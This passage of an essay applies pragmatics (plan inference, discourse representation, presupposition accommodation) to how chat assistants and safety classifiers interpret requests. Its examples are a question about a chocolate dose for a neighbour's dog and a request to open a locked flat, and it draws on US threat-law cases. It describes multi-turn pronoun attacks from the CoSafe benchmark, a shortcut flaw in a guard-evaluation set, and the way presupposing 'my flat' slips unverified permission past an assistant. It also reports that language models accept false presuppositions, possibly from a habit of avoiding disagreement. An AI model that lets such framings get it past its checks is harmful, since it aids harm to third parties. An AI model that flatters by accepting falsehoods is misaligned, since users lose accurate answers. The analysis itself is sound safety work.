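Grosz and Sidner's separate record of attention also handles long conversations better than a DRS does. A dog that the user mentioned forty turns ago remains accessible in a DRS permanently. In their model, things drop out of focus when the speakers finish with a topic. If the user complained about the dog, spent an hour on his tax return and then asked about chocolate, the assistant would have reason to ask what "it" was and less reason to connect the question with the complaint.

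### From the question to a plan

Computer scientists in the late 1970s tried to specify how a hearer infers a speaker's plan from an utterance. Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980) represents each action by its preconditions, its effects and the steps that carry it out. Passing someone the salt, for example, requires having the salt, and the effect is that the other person has it. A planner works backwards from a goal to an action that would achieve it, and then to that action's preconditions. A hearer reasons in the opposite direction, from what the speaker has done to what the speaker may be trying to achieve.

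In *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, Allen and Perrault describe a program that plays a clerk at a railway station information booth. In one example, a passenger asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Taken literally, the question is about whether the clerk knows. The clerk can infer in turn that the passenger wants the clerk to know the time, wants to hear it, and wants to know it. The clerk therefore replies, "Yes, at 3:15."

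The same kinds of rule, applied to conversation B, give this chain:

1. The user asks which amount of chocolate is dangerous for the dog, so he wants the assistant to tell him.
2. If the assistant tells him, he will know the amount. He therefore probably wants to know it.
3. Someone who knows the amount can use it to keep the dog safe, to decide whether it needs a vet, or to feed it enough to harm it. He may want to do one of these things.
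4. Feeding the dog a harmful amount could kill it, and then it would be gone.
5. He has written that he wants the dog gone. Of the plans so far, only the poisoning leads from his question to that goal.

The hearer first considers the harmful plan at step 3, when inferring what the user might do with the knowledge he wants. The plan is then one of several candidates, and the hearer would reach the same ones from conversation A. Step 5 gives the hearer the first reason to prefer the harmful plan. In A, the dog may already have eaten some chocolate and its owner presumably wants it to live, so the most natural plan ends with a call to the vet.

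The program built partial plans forward from the utterance and backward from speakers' expected goals, and tried to join them. Perrault and Allen lowered a plan's rating if its preconditions were false, the person could not carry it out, or its effects already held or were unwanted. In A, the unwanted effect counts against the poisoning plan. In B, nobody has said that the dog has eaten anything, which counts against the vet plan.

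None of these rules guarantees its conclusion, as Perrault and Allen say. Step 3 is especially weak here, because a poisoner does not strictly need to know the amount and could put out as much chocolate as he had. Knowing the smallest dangerous amount is more useful to someone deciding whether to worry, which is some evidence in the user's favour even in B.

The ratings also depend on what the designer has listed. When several incompatible inferences start from one point, the program divides that point's rating among them. If it divides the rating equally, poisoning gets a third when the designer lists two innocent uses for the answer and an eleventh when the designer lists ten, even though users are equally dangerous in both cases. The railway clerk largely avoided this problem because its only expected goals were boarding a train and meeting one. People come to a chat assistant with far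 more goals than that, and if the designer listed poisoning as an expected goal for every question about dogs, the program would sometimes find poisoning in A.

New information can overturn the inference. Suppose the user in B adds, "I'm putting cocoa-shell mulch along the fence tomorrow, and it always digs there." Cocoa shells can poison dogs, so he now has a good reason to ask, and the sentence about wanting the dog gone looks like ordinary irritation. The addition extends the DRS without removing any of its conditions, including the one that he wants the dog gone. But the hearer should withdraw the conclusion that the user plans to poison the dog, or at least hold it much less firmly, since the user could be lying about the mulch.

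Logicians call an inference defeasible if it is reasonable on the evidence but further evidence can overturn it without showing that any of the earlier evidence was false. The inference to a poisoning plan is defeasible, and so is Grice's derivation of an implicature. But a speaker who implicates something wants the hearer to reach the right conclusion and has a motive to correct a wrong one, while someone who hides a further intention would rather leave the hearer mistaken.

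Allen and Perrault noticed that a hearer can draw the same chain of inferences in two situations. The passenger may have intended the clerk to work out that she wanted the departure time, in which case her question was an indirect request for it. Or she may have wanted only a yes or no, and the clerk worked out the rest to be helpful. The difference matters when the clerk cannot give the time. The clerk owes her a reason if she was indirectly asking for the time, but can just answer yes or no if that was all she wanted.

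In B, the user clearly intends the assistant to follow steps 1 and 2. He may or may not intend it to go further. If he does, he is asking for an accomplice, and his plan is part of what he communicates. If he doesn't, the assistant has detected a further intention that he carelessly left visible. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, an earlier paper by Perrault, Allen and Cohen, leaves less room for this second possibility. It holds that a hearer may assume the speaker intended any inference the hearer can draw from their shared knowledge. That assumption is sensible for railway passengers but poor for people with something to hide. The paper's theory did not need to cover such people, because it was restricted to conversations in which both parties cooperate towards a single goal.

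They wanted their program to help people, so it had to look for obstacles in the other person's plan. If someone asks where the nearest service station is and it has closed, "It's closed" is a better answer than directions. An assistant that reasons this way in A will tell the owner to ring a vet at once if the dog has eaten any chocolate, which is more useful than a number alone. In B, the same reasoning gives it grounds to withhold the number and suggest what to do about a noisy dog. So an assistant that never tried to infer plans would be less helpful to the owner and less safe with the neighbour.

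### Putting the conversation into one message

A critic may object that none of this requires a conversation. Both users could have typed all their sentences into one message, and anyone can paste the transcript of a longer conversation into a single message. A classifier that reads one message at a time would then receive all the text. On this view, only the amount of text matters, however it is divided into messages.

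Discourse representation theory gives the critic some support. Monz defines merging two DRSs as taking the union of their referents and the union of their conditions. The result has no order and doesn't record where one message stopped and the next began. The user in B could write, "How much chocolate is dangerous for my neighbour's dog? It barks all night. I want it gone." The finished DRS would contain the same facts about him and the dog whether he sent that as one message or as three. The critic seems to be right about conversations as short as A and B, in which the user does all the talking.

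Longer conversations are harder to compress. Suppose the user asks about the neighbour's dog, gets an answer, and then writes that he wants the dog gone. The assistant answered before the hostile remark, but someone who reads the pasted transcript sees both together and may conclude that the assistant should have refused. In a conversation, the assistant has to reply before it has all the evidence, which a single message would supply at once. One label for the whole transcript cannot show which of the replies, if any, was a mistake.

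The user's meaning also depends on what the other party says. Suppose the assistant responds to the question in B by asking, "Has it eaten any?", and the user writes, "Not yet." After the assistant's question, this means that the dog has not eaten any chocolate, and it suggests that the user expects it to. The railway clerk could interpret "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" without a preceding question by relying on what passengers usually wanted, but no such expectation would give "Not yet" a definite meaning on its own. A designer who combined only the user's messages would lose this evidence. If the user types out both sides of the conversation himself, the assistant's side is only his report, and he can invent a reply in which it agreed to help.

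People also commit themselves to statements before they know how the conversation will go. Suppose the assistant refuses to answer the user in B, and he writes, "Sorry, I meant my own dog." He has already said that the dog is his neighbour's and that he wants it gone, and he cannot take this back without the assistant noticing. If he had written a single message, he could have deleted those statements before sending it and ended up with something like conversation A. Order also matters for reassurances. An assistant may reasonably give some weight to "I'd never hurt it" if the user writes it before the request, but it cannot have been a reason for answering if he writes it after getting the answer.

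A transcript that labels who wrote each turn and keeps the turns in order preserves most of this, even if a classifier receives it as one block of text. The critic has therefore shown that the boundary between two messages matters little in itself. But someone who accepts the argument still has to supply the speaker labels and the order of the turns, and decide at what point in the conversation the classifier must return a result.

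### Tests with pronouns

In 2024, Yu and colleagues released CoSafe, a set of 1,400 prompts for testing language models against attacks in which the user names something harmful in one turn and asks about it in a later turn using a word such as "it". For example, a user might mention forged banknotes and then ask how people make them.

This conversation is easier to classify than conversation B. Once a classifier identifies "them" as forged banknotes, the question is suspicious by itself. Replacing the pronoun in B produces a question about a dog, which the classifier still has to connect with what the user wants.

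Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found a serious flaw in a later collection of 1,800 conversations that extends CoSafe. Every conversation labeled as a gradual attack had three user turns, and every other conversation had one. A program that counted turns and ignored the words would therefore have scored perfectly.

Mishra and colleagues assembled a fairer test from 750 of the gradual attacks and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user turns. They measured how often a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier would get 1. A small version of Meta's guard classifier Llama Guard 3 got 0.695, and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard got 0.997. Mishra and colleagues' own classifier, trained only on synthetic conversations,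 got 0.919.

The large gap between the two ready-made classifiers suggests that some guards handle such conversations much better than others. It is less clear that Qwen3Guard succeeds by working out what the pronouns refer to. The harmless conversations came from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chats that users had made public, and the researchers matched them to the attacks by length. A classifier could probably tell many of them from the attacks by subject alone, since ordinary chats rarely mention subjects like forged banknotes. That shortcut would not work on conversations A and B, which share both their subject and their final question.

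## A request that takes permission for granted

The user in conversation B raised suspicion by writing that he wanted the dog gone. A more careful user can write an opening sentence that makes the next question look innocent. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant, "I'm locked out of my flat again. How do I open the door without the key?" Most readers will picture a forgetful tenant, but a burglar could send the same two sentences.

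### What the user presupposes

The user asserts only that they are locked out now. "My flat" presupposes that they have a flat, and "again" presupposes that they have been locked out before. "The door" and "the key" presuppose a door and a key that the assistant can identify.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes a standard way to separate presuppositions from assertions, which is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. Someone who says "I'm not locked out of my flat again" or asks "Am I locked out of my flat again?" doesn't claim to be locked out, but still takes it for granted that the flat exists. The question also takes an earlier lockout for granted. The negation is a less clear test of "again", because it is hard to tell whether the speaker is denying the lockout or the repetition. The encyclopedia recommends trying several constructions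 for this reason, and "Maybe I'm locked out of my flat again" gives the same result as the question.

Presuppositions also differ from implicatures. The driver who hinted at a bribe could add that he wasn't offering money, but the user can't add "but I have no flat" without taking back the first sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory*, someone who says "Pedro beats his donkey" is committed to Pedro's having a donkey. A burglar who writes "my flat" has therefore committed himself to a falsehood without asserting it.

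Strictly, though, he has not claimed to have permission to go in. "My flat" can refer to a flat that the speaker rents, one that he owns and has let to someone else, or one that he shared until a court ordered him to stay away. All three men could be "locked out", the last because his former partner changed the locks, and "again" would be accurate if she had changed them twice. The assistant infers a right of entry from "my flat" by also assuming that people may normally enter their own homes. That assumption is reasonable, but it can be wrong even when the presupposition is true.

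### The conversational scoreboard

Speakers constantly presuppose things that their hearers didn't know, yet conversations rarely break down as a result. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained this by comparing conversation with baseball. Lewis counts seven numbers as the score of a baseball game: the runs for each team, the half and number of the inning, and the strikes, balls and outs. These numbers determine which moves are correct, and each move changes them according to rules. A conversation also has a score, which includes what the parties presuppose, which things are most prominent, and which actions are permissible.

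In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has made a mistake, and nobody adds a fourth ball to the score to make his move correct. Lewis noted that the score in a conversation, by contrast, does tend to change so that whatever people say counts as correct. Accommodating a presupposition is one example. By Lewis's rule, if someone says something at time *t* that requires a presupposition *P*, and *P* was not in place just before *t*, then *P* comes into existence at *t*, within certain limits and provided nobody objects.

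This explains why it is odd to say "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children." The first half has already created the presupposition that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing. "I'm locked out of my flat again, and I have a flat" is odd for the same reason.

This works even if nobody is sincere, because Lewis required only that the parties take the presupposition for granted or act as if they do. If the assistant goes along with "my flat", a burglar who says it changes the conversational score just as a tenant would.

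Lewis had a separate rule for permissibility, illustrated with a master and a slave. When the master says that the slave may do something, the boundary of what is permissible moves to make the statement true, and only the master can move it by speaking. The user of a chat assistant has no such power over a stranger's home. Writing "my flat" can make the user's right of entry part of the common ground with the assistant without actually giving the user that right. The person who could give it is not in the conversation, so they cannot object.

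### Link if possible, otherwise accommodate

Lewis admitted that he had not stated his rule very well. Van der Sandt (1992) gives a more exact procedure in *Presupposition Projection as Anaphora Resolution*. As the chocolate example showed, his theory treats presuppositions much like pronouns. Bradley's (2025) course handout on the theory, also titled *Presupposition Projection as Anaphora Resolution*, sets out some of the evidence. In "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", a speaker can replace "it" with "his donkey", and the hearer will connect either expression to the donkey in the first half.

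The hearer first builds a record of the new sentence, with its presuppositions marked as unresolved, and merges it with the record of the conversation so far. The hearer then links each presupposition to a referent that fits it, which linguists call binding. If no referent fits, the hearer accommodates the presupposition, as with "my dog" in conversation A.

In *Bridging as Coercive Accommodation*, Bos, Buitelaar and Mineur add a step called bridging, which the hearer tries after linking and before accommodation. "When I go to a bar, the barkeeper always throws me out" sounds natural although the speaker has not mentioned a barkeeper, because people know that bars have them and can connect the two. The sentence sounds strange with "playground" in place of "bar".

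If the locked-out message opens the conversation, the hearer has nothing to link to at first:

| Expression | What the hearer finds | What the hearer does |
|---|---|---|
| my flat | No flat in the record | Accommodates a flat belonging to the user |
| again | No earlier lockout | Accommodates an earlier occasion when the user was locked out |
| the door | No door, but flats have doors | Bridges to the door of the user's flat |
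| the key | No key, but locked doors have keys | Bridges to the key for that door |

The hearer must also decide where to put accommodated material. Global accommodation adds it to the main record, as something true according to the whole conversation. Local accommodation adds it to a smaller record inside the main one, such as the record of what the speaker is denying.

Singh (2015), in *Presupposition projection*, notes that linguists commonly assume hearers prefer the main record. Bos and colleagues mention two of van der Sandt's limits on accommodation: the result must not contain a contradiction, and it must add something to the discourse.

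A contradiction can force the local option. If the user writes, "I'm not locked out of my flat, because I don't have a flat," adding a flat to the main record would contradict the second half, so the hearer adds it under the negation. The user is then denying that they both have a flat and are locked out of it. The locked-out message has no negation or "if" around "my flat", so the hearer can only add the flat to the main record.

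Binding can also remove the claim. In "If I had a flat in this building, how would I get into my flat without the key?", the hearer can link "my flat" to the imagined flat in the first half, so this user has not presupposed having a flat. A classifier that looked for the words "my flat" would treat the two users alike.

### What later turns build on

Once the hearer has resolved the presuppositions, the finished record no longer marks them as such. It includes the conditions that the flat belongs to the user and that the user is locked out, without showing that the user asserted only the lockout.

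Suppose the assistant asks what kind of lock it is, and the user replies, "The latch is the sloping kind. Would a bank card work?" The assistant links the latch to the door, and the door to the user's flat. Two turns later the user asks how to do it without waking the people downstairs, which would be worrying from a stranger but is considerate from a tenant who comes home late. If the user writes "my flat" again, the assistant can link it to the flat already in the record. The assistant had to accommodate the flat only once, at the start, and no later message leaves a gap that would prompt anyone to reconsider that assumption.

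Reading the whole conversation helped with the chocolate question because the earlier sentences were evidence against the user. Here the earlier sentence is evidence in the user's favour, but it comes from the user. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how often burglars would write it. If everyone who wants to get into a flat knows to call it "my flat", the phrase is no evidence of who is asking. A classifier that has learned from honest users to treat such phrases as reassuring will then make mistakes that a classifier not given the first sentence might avoid.

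### Manipulation through the background

Some philosophers think that presuppositions are especially useful to manipulators. Deigan's *Stupefying* (2022) discusses two such philosophers, Jason Stanley and Rae Langton, who both distinguish at-issue content, which a speaker presents as the main point, from background content. Stanley argues that propaganda typically works through background content. Langton describes "back-door speech acts", which rely on presuppositions and similar devices and tend to succeed by default. When someone says "Even George could win", hearers think about whether George could win and hardly notice that the speaker has called him an unpromising candidate.

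People can accept background content even when the main point is left unsettled. In one of Deigan's examples, someone asks whether Mary has stopped smoking, and the other person replies, "I don't know, I didn't even realize that she did smoke." The question remains open, but both now accept that Mary smoked.

Deigan turns these ideas into a theory to attack it. On that theory, hearers always attend to at-issue content before accepting it, but sometimes accept background content without attending to it. The theory therefore implies that a manipulator who wants to avoid scrutiny should use background content.

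Deigan objects that people often accept open assertions they don't understand. In the late 1920s Eben Byers began taking Radithor, a tonic of radium salts in water, after a minor injury. He may have heard promoters assert that alpha rays set up "revitalizing forces" in the glands. Deigan argues that Byers lacked the concepts to attend to the content of such a claim. Byers drank about 1,400 bottles in two years, which severely damaged his jaw.

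In a milder example, a visitor to an island in North Carolina asks about a holiday cottage and hears that "its pizer is all whopperjawed", meaning that its porch is crooked. The visitor says "Oh, okay" without understanding. Deigan argues that the specific claim about the porch must have entered the common ground, and not only the vaguer claim that something is wrong with the cottage. The visitor can now ask whether the other cottage has a whopperjawed pizer too, and "Yes, its air conditioning is broken" would be a bad answer. It would also be strange for the visitor to challenge the claim about the porch after accepting it.

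Deigan's examples refute the claim that manipulators can avoid scrutiny only by putting content in the background, but they don't show that open assertions escape scrutiny as often as presuppositions do. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites behavioural experiments in which people processed presupposed content faster and less thoroughly.

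For the locked-out user, a simpler version of Deigan's reply may matter more. The user could openly write, "I live here and I've lost my key," and the assistant would have no way to check it. If the user takes the claim for granted instead of stating it, the assistant may be less likely to notice it, but noticing it wouldn't let the assistant check it. AI companies therefore need rules for unverified claims about users, however the users phrase them.

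### Challenging the presupposition

On Lewis's account, accommodation happens only if nobody objects, so a hearer can stop it by objecting. For example, a hearer can answer "Even George could win" with "What do you mean, 'even George'?" Philosophers call this blocking. The hearer makes the presupposition explicit and declines to accept it until the speaker has defended it.

An assistant can refuse a request without blocking the assumption behind it. If it replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help you get into your flat", it withholds the instructions but accepts that the flat is the user's. A later request for help with the alarm "in my flat" could build on that. The refusal also leaves a real tenant locked out. To block the assumption, the assistant might ask, "Do you live there at the moment, and is anyone else inside?"

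Blocking doesn't verify anything, because a burglar can lie in reply. But it replaces the vague "my flat" with a definite claim to live there now, which the landlord and the former partner could not truthfully make, and it gives a liar more details to keep consistent. Some questions do this without sounding like accusations. For example, the assistant could ask whether the door locks by itself when it closes. The answer would help it give good advice, and a tenant could answer easily, although a burglar might know too.

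The assistant can also help without accepting the presupposition by making its answer conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who says "If Pedro has a donkey, he beats his donkey" is not committed to Pedro's having one. Similarly, the assistant can write, "If you rent a flat there, the letting agent may have a spare key to your flat." Here "your flat" refers to the flat in the "if" clause, so the assistant has not agreed that the user has one.

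The wording of the condition may matter. Bradley discusses the sentence "If John has grandchildren, his children will be happy." Having grandchildren entails having children, so on a rival theory by Lauri Karttunen and Irene Heim, the sentence does not presuppose that John has children. On van der Sandt's theory it does, because the first half mentions no children for "his children" to link to. "If you're the tenant, the agent may have a key to your flat" has the same form. Most readers would probably not think it presupposes that the user has a flat, perhaps because they link "your flat" to the flat a tenant would have.

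A conditional answer is a safeguard only if the help is useless to someone who doesn't meet the condition. An agent can check a name against a lease before handing over a key, but instructions for slipping a latch with a bank card work for anyone, even if they begin with "If this is your flat".

Challenging every presupposition would make conversation impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accommodation as a way to get uncontroversial information out of the way, as when a speaker mentions "Pedro's sister" to people who didn't know he had one. Sieker and colleagues note that hearers who don't know which pets a speaker has will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin. "My flat" is as ordinary as "my dog", and most people who write it are presumably telling the truth. A sensible policy would challenge a presupposition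 only when, if it were false, the answer would help with something harmful.

### Do language models reject false presuppositions?

Two 2025 studies by the same three researchers tested whether language models challenge what users take for granted. Both tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with questions in German about German politics.

Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 prompts, each presupposing that a politician had taken part in a rival party's conference. In one, they asked whether the audience had possibly applauded when a leader of the left-wing party Die Linke stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD. The prompts combined 23 expressions that trigger presuppositions with three sentence constructions, two levels of plausibility and eight pairings of parties. Each model answered every prompt three times, and seven people judged whether the model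 had rejected the falsehood, accepted it or answered too imprecisely to tell.

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested models with 882 questions that presupposed something false about a party's policies. One was whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency. The researchers took the parties' real positions from an official voting-advice tool and also asked the models about those positions directly to test their knowledge.

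| False presupposition | Model | Rejected | Accepted | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician at a rival conference | GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| | Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |
| Party's policy | GPT-4o | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| | Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |

GPT-4o did much worse on party policies, probably because those falsehoods were less obvious. Plausibility also mattered within the conference study, where GPT-4o accepted 18.1% of the falsehoods about ordinary activities such as speeches, but only 1.9% of those about unlikely ones such as karaoke. Possessives such as "my flat" had no consistent effect. GPT-4o rejected falsehoods in possessives less often than in any other type of expression (73.6%), mainly because it gave more imprecise answers, while Llama rejected them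 more often than in any other type (21.5%).

Ignorance explains only some of the failures. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a policy correctly, it rejected the matching false presupposition on all three attempts only 53% of the time. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may imitate the human habit of avoiding disagreement to spare others embarrassment. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, and 63.6% when it was no. This gap fits their suggestion, but also a simple bias towards answering yes.

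These studies tested misinformation about politics, not claims of permission. GPT-4o could have learned a party's position on the euro from its training, but no model could learn that way whether a particular user rents a particular flat. Lachenmaier and colleagues think a model should say when it cannot verify a presupposition. That is good advice about party policies, but an assistant that followed it every time a user said "my" would question even ordinary claims, such as having a dog, a boss or a headache. The three models also date from spring 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

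Neither study reports how often the models wrongly rejected true presuppositions. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to questions with true presuppositions but did not analyse them. A model that objected to every presupposition would have scored perfectly on the published measure, even though it would also have challenged tenants who had lost their keys. A test of permission claims would need to count objections to true claims as mistakes too. It could give a model three versions of the same request about a door, one with "my flat", one with "I live in this flat" and one with neither, and compare how often the model answers, refuses or asks a question first.

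## Threats in court

An assistant that receives the message about the locked flat has to decide at once whether to help, and it may know nothing about the user except what they have typed. Judges and juries trying someone for making a threat have more evidence. They can hear from the people who received the words, look at the speaker's phone records, and learn what happened afterwards. They also need to be more certain, because they can send the speaker to prison.

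In three decisions between 1969 and 2023, the US Supreme Court gradually separated the question of what an utterance conveyed to its audience from the question of what the speaker had in mind about how the audience would take it. People tend to confuse the two when they talk about harmful intent.

Neither question is about whether the speaker planned any violence. In *Virginia v. Black*, a 2003 case about cross burning, the Court said that a speaker can make a punishable threat without meaning to carry it out, because the threat itself puts people in fear. A man who tells his neighbour that he will poison her dog, only to scare her into keeping it quiet, may be guilty of making a threat. The man who asked about chocolate and told nobody his plan has threatened no one. The law of threats is mostly about what speakers communicate, while the worry about the chocolate question is about what the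 asker plans to do with the answer.

### A remark at a rally

Robert Watts, aged 18, joined a discussion of police brutality at a rally in Washington in August 1966. When someone suggested that young people should get more education before giving their views, Watts replied that the army had classified him as fit for the draft and expected him at a medical examination on Monday, but he was not going. If they ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J.", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. An army investigator heard him, and a jury convicted him under a 1917 law against threatening the president.

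The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969). Watts had spoken during a political debate, his remark was conditional on an event he had vowed would never happen, and both he and his listeners laughed. The Court called the remark "political hyperbole" and accepted his lawyer's description of it as a crude way of opposing the president.

Conditional wording alone could not have produced this result. A robber who says "If you don't hand over the money, I'll shoot" makes a serious threat, and the condition gives the victim a reason to obey. Watts's condition was different because he had just said he would refuse to serve, so by his own account he would never hold the rifle. The laughter is weaker evidence, since people also laugh when they are nervous, but it would be an odd response from people who thought he was serious about killing the president. Someone who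 read only his words about the president in an investigator's notes would not know about his earlier refusal or the laughter.

The justices hardly disagreed about what Watts meant. Justices Fortas and Harlan dissented because the Court had decided the case without hearing argument. Appeals court judges had disagreed about his meaning earlier, when they upheld the conviction by two votes to one. The Supreme Court also said little about Watts's state of mind. It doubted the appeals court's definition of a "willful" threat, but held that the government first had to prove that there was a real threat.

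### Lyrics on Facebook

Anthony Elonis, an amusement park worker in Pennsylvania, began posting violent lyrics on Facebook under a rapper's pseudonym after his wife left him in 2010. When she got a protective order against him, he told her in a post to fold it up and put it in her pocket, and asked whether it was "thick enough to stop a bullet". Another post mentioned the number of elementary schools nearby and "the most heinous school shooting ever imagined". After an FBI agent visited him, he wrote about cutting the agent's throat.

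The context supported both sides. Elonis described his lyrics as fictitious and therapeutic, wrote about his right to free speech, and based one post on a comedy sketch. But his wife testified that the posts had made her fear for her life. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as a serious expression of an intent to harm someone. The jury convicted him on four of five counts.

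In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. The federal law at issue did not mention the speaker's state of mind, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts normally assume a criminal must be aware of the facts that make his conduct wrong. Here, that fact was the threatening nature of the posts. Under the judge's instruction, the jury could have convicted Elonis for failing to notice how others would read him. The Court said that a jury could convict him if he had posted in order to threaten, or had known that readers would see a threat. It did not decide whether awareness of a risk would be enough, or rule on the constitutional right to free speech.

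Justice Alito agreed that carelessness was not enough to convict, but he wanted the Court to say that awareness of a risk was enough. He complained that lower courts would now have to guess whether it was. He also thought context distinguished Elonis from professional musicians, because audiences are unlikely to take a recorded song as a threat to a real person, while a post aimed at a particular victim is more alarming. Justice Thomas dissented. He would have upheld the conviction because Elonis knew what words he was posting and understood their ordinary meaning, which comes close to finding the guilty state of mind in the choice of words itself.

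Despite the ruling, an appeals court upheld Elonis's convictions in 2016, because it was sure that any jury would have found that he knew people would read his posts as threats. He wrote the line about the bullet after his wife obtained the order, when he had every reason to know that she was afraid of him.

### Hundreds of messages to a singer

Between 2014 and 2016 Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a Colorado singer, C.W., whom he had never met. She never answered and repeatedly blocked him, but he opened a new account each time. Some messages were friendly, such as "Good morning sweetheart" and an offer to get her something from the shop. Others suggested that he was watching her, including "Was that you in the white Jeep?" A few were hostile, including one that contained the sentence "Die." C.W. stopped walking alone and cancelled performances.

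Colorado charged him with stalking. The courts there asked whether a reasonable person would find his messages threatening in the circumstances, but not whether he realised they would. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

The Supreme Court set the conviction aside in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Justice Kagan's majority opinion kept the two questions apart. Whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, not on the author's state of mind. But the constitutional protection of free speech means that a state cannot punish the author unless he was at least reckless, which means that he was aware of a substantial risk that others would see a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. The four mental states that lawyers usually distinguish apply to threats as follows:

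| Mental state | The speaker's attitude to the message | Enough under the Constitution? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the audience to take it as a threat | Yes |
| Knowledge | Knows that the audience will do so | Yes |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial risk that the audience will do so, and sends it anyway | Yes |
| Negligence | Does not notice the risk, though a reasonable person would | No |

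Only the first row describes a communicative intention in Grice's sense. A reckless speaker may hope nobody will be frightened, so a court can punish a threat without finding that the speaker intended one. Kagan chose recklessness as a compromise. Ignoring what speakers were aware of might make careful people keep quiet for fear of misjudging their audience, while requiring a purpose to threaten would let many speakers go free even though they knew they were terrifying someone.

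Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. She thought speakers were already protected enough by a test that asked how a reasonable person would view the message in its full context. She warned that the new rule would help speakers who are deluded, who pretend not to have understood, or who leave no evidence of what they were thinking. The first concern could apply to Counterman, whose lawyers said that he was mentally ill and believed C.W. was in contact with him. If so, he may not have been aware of any risk that his messages would seem threatening, even though they frightened her.

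Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have accepted recklessness as the required state of mind only in cases like this one, where someone combines threatening words with repeated, unwanted contact. For a single heated remark, she was inclined to require proof that the speaker intended to threaten. On her view, the state of mind prosecutors must prove depends partly on how many utterances they are prosecuting.

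### Is the intent in the series?

Stalking laws punish a course of conduct, so no single act has to be a crime on its own. The Colorado law applied to anyone who repeatedly communicated with a person in a way that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress, and that did cause such distress. The main federal stalking law defines a course of conduct as a pattern of two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose".

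The series of messages affects what each one means. An offer to get something from the shop is considerate when it comes from a flatmate, but from a stranger whom C.W. had blocked, it assumed a shared life that did not exist. She never wrote to him, but her blocks were her part of the exchange, and they made his next greeting a refusal to leave her alone. A program that read all his messages but had no record of the blocks would miss some of the best evidence against him.

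One could argue that the intent, too, lies in the series. Stalking takes many acts, so it would be a mistake to look for a separate intention to stalk in each "good morning". If someone had asked Counterman why he was opening yet another account, a truthful answer would probably have mentioned the whole attempt to reach C.W., not just the next message.

A person can intend a whole series of messages before sending more than one. Suppose a man resolves to frighten a singer with a year of messages, and the police arrest him after the first. He already intended the whole series, though his course of conduct had barely begun. Now suppose another man writes each message on impulse and never thinks about the previous one. Over two years he may send exactly what Counterman sent, and cause as much distress, without ever intending the whole series. He may still be reckless if he knows, as he sends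 a message, how it will look after all the others.

The series of messages therefore seems to be the harmful act, and often what the speaker intends, while the intention or recklessness belongs to the speaker. The word "evidencing" in the federal law fits this view because it means the pattern is a sign of a purpose. The Supreme Court did not need to decide this question, since its rule concerns what the speaker was aware of, however many messages the charge covers.

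A long series of messages is not always much better evidence than a short one. Suppose someone who wants to frighten C.W. is twice as likely to send each of ten messages as a fan who wrongly thinks she is in touch with him. If the messages were independent evidence, together they would favour an intent to frighten by 1,024 to one. But a deluded fan who writes "Good morning sweetheart" once will probably write it again, so the tenth greeting adds almost nothing to the first. A message showing that the sender understood why she had blocked him would add far more.

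### When only one reading is reasonable

Elonis and Counterman mostly wrote openly. People who make threats for a living tend to be more careful, and may hint so that they can deny the threat later, like the driver who wanted to bribe a policeman. Camp argues that hinting makes it harder, but not impossible, to hold speakers liable, in court as in conversation. On this account, liability depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to interpret the utterance in context, not on what the speaker later claims to have meant. Courts demand stronger evidence than people do in conversation, and American courts also give weight to free speech.

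One of Camp's examples comes from a 1926 newspaper report about bank robbers in Detroit. They picked up a cashier in the street, asked after his children, remarked that he had a nice little family, and asked whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to break it up. A kind relative could have said most of this. The cashier could not know whether the robbers meant kidnapping or murder, but on Camp's account this vagueness should not protect the robbers, because every reasonable interpretation included harm to his family.

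Cases are harder to decide when people disagree about which interpretations are reasonable. In 2017 President Trump told the FBI director, James Comey, that he hoped Comey could let go of an investigation into Michael Flynn, a former adviser. At a Senate hearing, Senator James Risch pointed out that the president had only expressed a hope. Comey agreed that the words were not an order, but said he had taken them as a direction because the president had said them to him alone. Others replied that Trump was just expressing his feelings. Both sides knew the exact words but disagreed about whether Trump had used them to give a direction. The relationship between speaker and listener matters a lot, since a manager's "I hope the report will be ready by noon" is often an instruction, while the same words from a colleague may express only a hope.

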